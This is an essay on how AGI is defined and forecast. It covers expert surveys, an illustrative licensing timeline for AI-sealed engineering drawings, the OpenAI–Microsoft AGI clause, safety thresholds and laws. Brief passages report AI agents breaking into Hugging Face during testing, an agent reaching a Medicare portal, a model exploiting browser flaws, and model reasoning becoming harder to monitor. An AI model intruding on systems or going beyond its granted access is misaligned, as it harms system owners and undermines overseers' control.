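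Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is put. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Another framing effect in the 2023 survey is easier to measure. Researchers who estimated the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who estimated the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is only a quarter of the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

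The two questions also differ in an assumption unrelated to tasks and occupations, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group might have allowed for wars or other disasters. By 2037 the average probability was roughly 30% for HLMI and 10% for FAOL. For disruption alone to explain that difference, researchers would have to expect a disaster to stop AI in two out of three of the cases in which it would otherwise have succeeded by 2037, and few people are that pessimistic about the next decade or so.

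Question order is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, researchers had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. So they had just thought about the hardest occupations, which determine when full automation arrives. HLMI also depends on the hardest tasks, but nobody asked the HLMI group to name one, so some of them may have overlooked those tasks. For example, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, three years longer than their forecast for HLMI. This comparison is only suggestive, because HLMI has to beat human workers, who hadn't solved those problems either.

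Perhaps researchers think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The survey gives some evidence against this too. It asked when AI could physically install the wiring in a new house, and the answer was 17 years, seven years sooner than HLMI. The occupations that people named as the last to go weren't especially physical either. The five most common categories were:

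- computing and mathematics, with 91 answers
- the sciences, with 77
- healthcare practitioners and technicians, with 56
- management, with 49
- arts, design, entertainment, sport and media, with 39

This list is also the survey's best clue about standing. Doctors need licences and managers answer for other people's work, so some researchers may have named these jobs because of the responsibility. But computing, mathematics and science make up more than half of the answers in these five categories, and hardly any laws require a licence to write a program or prove a theorem. Researchers may simply have named the jobs they know best.

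The preprint by Grace and colleagues suggests one more explanation, which the journal version leaves out. While testing the questions, they got the impression that some people might think FAOL requires adoption, despite the instruction to ignore it. A researcher who made this mistake might well have included in their forecast the years it takes to change licensing laws.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was ten years at the 10% mark and 69 at the 50% mark. If researchers had added a fixed number of years for adoption, it would be about the same at every probability. The gap also shrank from 104 years to 56 between 2022 and 2024, although no wave of new laws had made it easier for machines to hold jobs. In each of the last three surveys, FAOL was about four times as far away as HLMI, so researchers seem to stretch the whole timescale when asked about occupations. Adoption could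 still explain this pattern, since some researchers may expect a short delay and others a delay of a century.

The surveys therefore don't show that standing causes any of the gap. Even if many researchers included adoption, they could have been thinking of retraining, old equipment or customers who prefer people. AI Impacts could test for the effect of standing by telling a random half of the FAOL group to assume that every licensing board and insurer will accept a machine that does the work well enough. If that half gave much earlier dates, the others must have been counting legal permission as part of the forecast.

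### A forecast of what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make better predictions. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercially available system meeting two conditions:

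- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

This definition sets a higher standard than HLMI for the quality of the work but a lower one for everything else, since it leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine cost more than a person. Allowing that tenth also removes most of the effect of requiring standing, because an AI that could not sign anything would still qualify if signing made up less than a tenth of each job's tasks. The system does have to be on the market, so GPT-6.1 Astra could not have counted while OpenAI was withholding it, however well it did the work.

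The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

Someone who held all these median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and would put it at 50% by about 2057. That makes 2057 a better figure than 2050 to compare with AI Impacts' 2042, though the comparison is still rough because different people answered, more than a year apart.

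A panel vote settles the institute's question, so the answers are forecasts of how the panel will vote. Voting avoids having to test a system in hundreds of occupations, but it makes the date depend on how members interpret the definition. A member who believes that nothing can be human-level without being accountable might vote no, which could delay the date even though the definition doesn't mention accountability.

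An earlier question to the same panel shows how confusing forecasts of votes can be. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match. Like AI Impacts, it told people to consider capabilities, not adoption, and to ignore regulation, among other things. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress, and the institute initially reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

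*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from November 2025, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a description and one who is 51% sure should both answer 30%. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote doesn't put the chance of winning at 55%. A co-author of the report defended the method, which treats the panel's later judgement as a substitute for the truth, but agreed that the institute should word the results more carefully. By early December the institute had changed its report to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

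The post also objected that even the "slow" description was ambitious. In that description, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Offering this as the lowest option might lead people to expect more progress, an effect called anchoring. The report's author replied that some people thought the slow description had already come true.

The 2026 question about AGI avoids the mistake about vote shares because it is directly about the probability that more than half the panel will agree. It also has no set of scenarios to anchor on. But the author's reply suggests that if panel members can't agree on what AI can do now, a majority might recognise AGI years before or after AI meets the definition.

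### Definitions with earlier dates

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, runs two long-standing questions on AGI. One is about "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, answer questions that require common sense, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The other is about the first general AI system, which must assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine.

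Neither question mentions a licence, a signature or anyone's willingness to use the machine. A robot that built the car would pass even if no factory could insure it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2025 Metaculus median of 2031 but don't specify which question it answers. That is earlier than any 50% date in the AI Impacts surveys, but Metaculus forecasts can change quickly. The median had been 2039 two years before.

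Under a loose enough definition, many researchers think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article, reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% said AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, so these percentages are imprecise. But "a wide range" of tasks is far less than "every" task, which probably explains much of the difference from AI Impacts' date of 2042.

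### A timeline for the school roof

None of these forecasts separates the date when a machine can do the work from the date when people allow it to. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* comes closer. It gives a 50% chance that by 2034 there will be AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It also gives a 50% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI does half of such jobs, will last less than ten years. For comparison, it says personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. The gap includes regulation and the time needed to release the AI and train it for particular uses, so it doesn't show how much of the delay is legal.

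The town with the school roof shows how the parts fit together. **All figures here are invented.** Suppose that by 2030 an AI's structural drawings are as good as a licensed engineer's in blind reviews. The licensing board won't let the AI seal them yet, because a blind review can miss rare mistakes. The board first wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one roof in 1,000 has a serious defect.

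If the true rate of defects is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* roofs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For small values of *p*, this probability falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the AI needs about 3,000 roofs without a serious defect. If builders put up 1,000 such roofs a year, with licensed engineers still sealing the AI's drawings, the last would be finished in 2033. If hidden defects take five years to appear, the board would have its evidence in 2038. The legislature and the board would then need four years to change the rules, so the AI would get its seal in 2042.

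| Illustrative case | AI can do the drawings | Proof of reliability | Permission to seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2030 | 2038 | 2042 |
| The AI is ready three years sooner | 2027 | 2035 | 2039 |
| The legislature takes 14 years instead of four | 2030 | 2038 | 2052 |
| The legislature acts while the testing is under way | 2030 | 2038 | 2038 |
| A new model replaces the old one in 2033 and testing restarts | 2030 | 2041 | 2045 |

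A forecaster could be exactly right about AI in 2030 and still be wrong by ten years about the seal because she misjudged the legislature. Faster progress might delay the proof if developers replace their models before anyone has tested them for long enough.

The proof takes so long because the board wants far more reliability than most forecasts of capability require. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on text-based tasks. If recent trends continue, they expect leading models to complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, where success means only "minimally sufficient quality". Even at 97%, three attempts in every 100 would fail. That failure rate may be fine for a first draft that somebody will read, but it is about 30 times what the board would accept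 in roofs.

Insurers could make the dates earlier or later. One might cover the AI's roofs after 500 good ones and charge more for the uncertainty, which would give the legislature a reason to act early. But if the state allowed the seal in 2042 and every insurer refused to cover it until 2045, hardly any builder would use it before then.

The law might also never change. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that her state will ever let an AI seal drawings. Then she has no 50% date for standing, even if she is certain that the AI will be good enough by 2030.

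A forecast of standing also depends heavily on which legislature the question is about. Suppose each of the 50 American states independently has a 2% chance each year of allowing the seal. A particular state would take 34 years to reach a 50% chance of having allowed it, but there would be a 64% chance that at least one state allows it within the first year. States copy and react to one another, so the real difference would probably be smaller. Still, changing "a state" to "most states" could move the forecast by decades, as changing "tasks" to "occupations" did for AI Impacts.

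### Two questions about standing

A good forecasting question about standing has to be about an event that outsiders can check without deciding whether the AI deserves standing, and it has to name the legislature, regulator or insurer whose decision counts. The two questions below would do this for prescriptions and medical scans, where the decisions seem likely to come soonest.

**Before 1 January 2032, will a US state allow an AI system to issue a prescription without naming any human as the prescriber?** The answer is yes if a law, regulation or written waiver allows this and a pharmacy has dispensed a drug on such a prescription. Temporary pilots and arrangements in which a company pays for mistakes both count. The answer is no if every AI prescription still carries a clinician's name, even if the clinician never sees the case. Utah's current pilots don't count for this reason.

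**Before 1 January 2032, will a malpractice insurer cover a US hospital for scans that software reads and no physician reviews?** The answer is yes if a named hospital has bought such a policy and the insurer has either filed it with a state insurance department or published its wording. Published wording is enough because insurers can sell some specialised policies without filing them. A software maker's own warranty or product liability insurance doesn't count, so the promise that comes with IDx-DR is excluded.

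A yes to the prescription question might be weak evidence about AI, because Utah could bring it about by changing one agreement. A yes to the insurance question would be better evidence that the software is good, since the insurer loses money if it isn't. Either would show that an institution had stopped requiring a person's name, but not that the machine itself can be held responsible, because a company would still be paying.

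Forecasters should also say when they expect the AI to match doctors in blind comparisons on the same prescriptions or scans. AI Impacts asked different people about tasks and about occupations, so nobody can tell how far apart any one researcher would place the two dates. If the same person estimates when the AI will be able to do the work and when it will be permitted to, the difference is her estimate of the delay. She could also give the chance that it will be permitted by 2032 if it matches doctors by 2029. If that chance is still low, she mainly doubts that the legislature or the insurer will agree.

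## Which definition laws, contracts and safety policies should use

Most rules would work better if they replaced "AGI" with something more specific, such as a dangerous ability, a date or the name of whoever has to pay. A vague definition of AGI may leave a forecaster unable to tell whether she was right, but Microsoft and OpenAI had more to lose, because for years much of their commercial agreement depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. They now seem to have removed that condition, and the main AI laws never had one like it.

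### The Microsoft agreement

The test in OpenAI's 2018 charter is whether AI outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". The word "valuable" makes this test depend partly on standing, though it appears to measure only capability. The town with the school roof is paying for sealed drawings and can't build from unsealed ones, so a strict reader could say that the AI doesn't outperform the engineer at the work the town is buying, however well it draws.

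When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The companies needed a more concrete test than OpenAI's charter to decide when that had happened. The Information reported that under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could earn the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

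Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but they measure something else. A company could earn $100 billion from one popular but narrow product. A very general AI might earn much less if competitors drove prices down, or if licensing boards and insurers kept it out of the best-paid jobs. The $100 billion figure also came from the investors' contracts, so if they had negotiated a higher limit on their profits, the threshold for AGI would have been higher too.

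The companies changed the process in October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Verification would have ended three things:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the arrangement that kept OpenAI's programming interface on Microsoft's Azure cloud
- the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft
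- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models built after AGI, through 2032 in any case. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, so that provision, at least, uses a quantity the companies could measure.

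The panel meant that OpenAI could no longer stop its payments just by making a declaration. However, OpenAI apparently still chose when to make one, and the companies didn't say in their announcement which definition the panel would apply. The definition matters a great deal because it affects when the payments can stop. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year (an invented figure), a definition that a system met two years sooner would save OpenAI $10 billion.

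If the October 2025 terms had still applied when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, the result would have depended on the panel's definition of AGI.

| Definition | Would GPT-6 Astra have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights? |
|---|---|
| Brockman's personal judgement | Yes, on the day of the launch |
| OpenAI's charter | Not on the published evidence, which included no GDPval score |
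| Ability to earn about $100 billion in profit | Only if the panel believed a forecast of OpenAI's business |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ability profile | Unknown, since nobody had published a score for Astra |
| Chollet's learning efficiency, judged by ARC-AGI-3 alone | Perhaps, depending on which harness the panel accepted |
| Standing | No, because no AI could hold a responsible post in its own name |

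A standing definition would have protected Microsoft the longest, but it would have been a strange choice for this contract because a legislature could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights by giving AI legal personality, even if OpenAI's models had not improved.

The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but it strongly implies that the AGI clause is gone. Willison inferred this the same day, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported it. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, Brockman later confirmed it at the Astra launch, saying there was "no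 contractual AGI triggering anymore". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as saying that he now considered AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a Brazilian report, says the panel no longer exists, but Aguilera Briones points out that the public documents don't settle this or explain why the companies changed the terms. A date and a cap seem much better suited to a contract, because each company can work out the most it could owe or receive without judging whether Astra is intelligent.

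### Safety policies and dangerous abilities

In early September OpenAI gave Astra a second label, "Critical" in cybersecurity, under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous abilities. This label had more practical effect than Brockman's talk of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that a Critical model can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. OpenAI said that during testing Astra found and used two unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's browser. The company therefore restricted the model's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users.

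The Critical threshold depends on what a model can do to a well-defended target, so OpenAI could apply it without deciding whether Astra can drive a car, remember last week or take responsibility for its mistakes. If the restriction had depended on human-level AI, OpenAI would first have had to settle the argument among Brockman, Legg and Walsh.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July needed no standing to do so. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, a Swiss report, says that Astra wasn't involved and that OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity only days later. A safeguard that applied only to models their developer calls AGI would probably not have covered these agents, because the attack came almost two months before Brockman made his claim.

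Safety policies can also accept more false alarms than contracts can. Suppose delaying a release costs $50 million, and there is a 2% chance that the model would otherwise cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the delay is worthwhile, even though it would be unnecessary 98 times in 100. No company would agree to give up its exclusive rights on evidence that weak. Aguilera Briones similarly distinguishes definitions meant to trigger protection early from those meant to settle whether AGI has arrived.

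A precise threshold doesn't settle who decides whether a model has met it. This matters because a company can be reluctant to label its own model dangerous or too eager to label it AGI. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its framework, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic also certifies itself under its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it publishes risk reports and a log of changes and says it wants independent external review.

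### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

OpenAI brought the comparison with people back into safety policy on 30 November 2026. Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

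OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. In practice, models predict fragments of words, and different companies' models divide text differently. To compare them fairly, you need to use the same text and a common unit, such as the character.

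Perplexity can show whether one model predicts text better than another, but it is a poor guide to how either compares with people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, when it was still bad at most jobs. OpenAI says it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but nearly all of the comparison with people would have to come from those other evaluations.

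OpenAI's condition for passing the first threshold seems more useful. It would depend on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Blick reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so this is already a practical concern. Monitorability affects whether people can reasonably take responsibility for an AI's work, though it is distinct from both task skill and standing.

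The proposal is still a long way from a usable rule. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### What the laws measure

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as those models improve. As enacted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

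California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶ operations.

Developers can estimate this number before they start training. A common approximation is

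operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold and well below California's. Nobody has to test the model or agree on what intelligence is.

But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models legislators meant to cover. A model can also improve a lot after training, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI changed its memory settings. A computing threshold therefore works best for deciding which developers must test their models, with the required safeguards then based on the results. The EU partly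 allows for this problem by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

None of these thresholds requires human-level ability. California's act comes closest in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model could cause such an incident by, for example, giving "expert-level assistance" in making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. This compares the model with people, but only with experts in one dangerous field.

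The act also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This wording lets the legislature address the harm without deciding whether a machine can commit a crime, and it leaves the duties with the developer.

Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The commitments that the Associated Press reported are about how companies govern themselves, and include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could meet all of those reported commitments without knowing whether any of its models was superintelligent.

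The timing of a rule can matter as much as its threshold. The Next Web reported that the American government's review of GPT-6.1 Astra before release was voluntary, and that the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once the model is on the market. The Commission could not have used those powers on Astra while OpenAI was withholding it, however capable it was. This is a serious gap if agents can cause harm during a developer's own tests, as they did in July.

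### Liability and employment rules

A liability threshold based on human-level ability would give companies the wrong incentives. If developers stopped being liable for what an AI did once it reached the human level, they would declare AGI as soon as they could. If liability became stricter at that level, they would argue that their models hadn't reached it, citing tasks that an eight-year-old can do and the models can't. A court shouldn't have to decide whether an AI is human-level before an injured person gets any money.

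Laws, contracts and safety policies should name the party that must answer for an AI's actions, however capable the AI is. At an Australian hearing in October 2026 about an OpenAI agent's access to a Medicare portal, an OpenAI executive answered for the agent. Even if the agent could have explained its actions perfectly, it couldn't have committed OpenAI to pay compensation or change its controls.

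Some employment rules also require a person regardless of how well the software performs. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Under it, only a person may decide to suspend or close a rider's account, and the rider is entitled to an explanation and a contact person to discuss it with. Software might make fewer mistakes about which riders had cheated, but a rider would still want a person who could hear her side and reverse the decision. The human overseers in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act serve a similar purpose for a different set of systems.

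Ability still matters in liability law, because it affects what counts as reasonable care. A hospital might be negligent if it refused to use software that was much better than radiologists at finding a certain tumour, or if it relied on software that was worse. In either case a court would compare the software with radiologists on one kind of scan, and would have no reason to ask whether the software was human-level in general.

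Rules based on standing have their own weakness, because companies can satisfy them just by naming someone as responsible. Someone who approves 300 account closures an hour isn't really deciding any of them. Legislators who want more than someone to blame should also require that the person has the information, time and authority to disagree with the machine. That makes the rule more expensive to follow and may not be worth it for trivial decisions.

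### Dropping the term

These examples make a good case for leaving "human-level" out of rules altogether. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, advises people who seem to be arguing about a word to stop using it and say what they mean in other terms. The post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* applies this advice to that phrase. In the school roof example, someone who calls the AI human-level would have to say that its drawings do as well as an engineer's in blind reviews, and someone who disagrees would have to say that the AI can't seal them. They can agree on both facts and then discuss whether the town should change its rules.

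In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research and grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed replacing AGI with PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky wanted to avoid some of the baggage of the debate about AGI. He also thought something narrower than AGI could transform the world, because faster research would speed up everything that depends on it.

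PASTA is a more useful term than AGI for someone worried about sudden technological change, because it names the ability that would cause the change. But it doesn't completely avoid the dispute about standing. Testing a new drug requires an ethics committee's approval and a doctor who takes responsibility for the patients. If AI does everything except give that approval, a forecaster still has to decide whether it has automated drug research.

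In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden economic effects, because companies need a long time to build products around a new ability and reorganise their work. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was an obvious event with immediate consequences. If they are right, a law written to take effect when AGI arrives would have no clear start date.

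Their argument works much better for jobs than for cyberattacks. A hospital may take ten years to change how it reads scans, but an attacker doesn't have to retrain any staff or persuade an insurer. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face within days. A sudden threshold may therefore make sense for a dangerous ability even if the economy has none.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*. They argue that any account of intelligence involves value judgments, such as which abilities are worth having and whose needs count. OpenAI's charter, for example, counts work that people pay for. A system that excelled at caring for a sick parent at home would get little credit, because families usually do this without pay. More evidence about the system wouldn't settle whether the charter should count such care.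 Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn that the shared label creates an illusion of consensus, and recommend that researchers state more specific goals.

The main objection to dropping the term is that specific lists leave things out. A safety policy might list cyberattacks and biological weapons but miss a danger nobody thought of, such as a model that is very good at persuading people. With a broad idea like AGI, people at least know to watch for general improvement. But a policy can do this without the term, for instance by requiring a new review whenever a model does much better than its predecessor on many different tests. Researchers and journalists will keep using "AGI" in conversation, which does little harm as long as no payment or safeguard depends on the term.

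### Who writes, certifies and revises the definition

A definition can be perfectly clear and still be a bad public standard if one interested company controls it. Aguilera Briones developed a framework called DAF-AGI to check for this as well as for clarity. It first rates a definition low, partial or high on each of five criteria:

- whether somebody could test it and agree on the result
- whether it requires breadth across different areas
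- whether it says if the system must act autonomously
- whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with
- whether its meaning stays the same over time

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the differences. None of the definitions he examined scored high on everything. Hendrycks and colleagues' ability profile and Chollet's learning efficiency did best, with three high ratings each, while OpenAI's charter got "partial" on all five. Chollet's definition lost a high rating for stability because ARC Prize replaced the first version of its test with a harder one, so scores on the two aren't comparable. Any public standard based on a benchmark would have the same problem, and somebody would have to decide when and how to replace the test.

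The framework's audit then covers who controls the definition: who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the result, and who may revise it. The answers are recorded but not scored, and Aguilera Briones adds that having a stake in a definition doesn't make it false.

The Microsoft agreement shows why the audit is useful. In the early years OpenAI apparently made the initial determination itself, although it stood to gain. The 2025 terms required outside experts to verify the declaration, but OpenAI still made it. By April 2026 the two companies had redesigned the arrangement twice in seven years. As Aguilera Briones points out, they could change it whenever both agreed, but a government that had copied their definition into law would have had no say in the changes.

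OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 leaves most of the same audit's questions unanswered. OpenAI wrote the proposal, chose perplexity as its preferred measure and published its own scores. The company would have to obey the limits but would also benefit if they slowed its competitors. The proposal doesn't say who would certify a model or hear an appeal. It says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence but offers no procedure for deciding.

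Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. He cites an index in which 19 Latin American countries receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI, although they produce about 6.6% of the world's output. Such a country can't easily build its own leading models, but it can employ people to check whether an imported threshold suits it, and it can refuse later revisions that don't. This would cost much less than a data centre. Shared definitions also help small countries by making results comparable and lowering costs, and Aguilera Briones accepts them as long as each country can still object.

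DAF-AGI is still untested, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody knows whether other people would reach the same ratings. There is no evidence that DAF-AGI helps standards bodies or governments make better decisions. He also discloses that its adoption would help his wider research programme. The audit questions seem useful even without testing, because most of the answers are already on record, but the ratings need independent trials before anyone relies on them.

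### A definition for each purpose

The last column of this table matters as much as the middle one, because even a suitable definition can fail if the party applying it gains from the result.

| Purpose | Suitable definition or condition | Who should apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and exclusive rights between companies | A date, a sum of money or a named test result, with no mention of AGI | An auditor or arbitrator whom neither company controls |
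| Safeguards on a dangerous model | A specific dangerous ability, with a margin for error | Outside evaluators with access before release and during internal use |
| Deciding which developers a law covers | Computing power and revenue, with a power to add models that tests show to be dangerous | A regulator that can update the threshold |
| Compensation for harm | The party that supplied or used the AI, whatever its ability | A court |
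| Dismissals and other serious decisions about workers | Standing: a person with the time, information and authority to decide | A labour regulator or court |
| Letting AI replace a licensed professional | Proven reliability in that work, plus a party that answers for mistakes | The licensing board, with the legislature's permission |
| Forecasting | Stated tasks and a stated human comparator, with separate dates for ability and permission | A judge named in advance |
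| Tracking research progress | A full profile of abilities, without a single pass mark | Researchers who publish their tests and record every revision |
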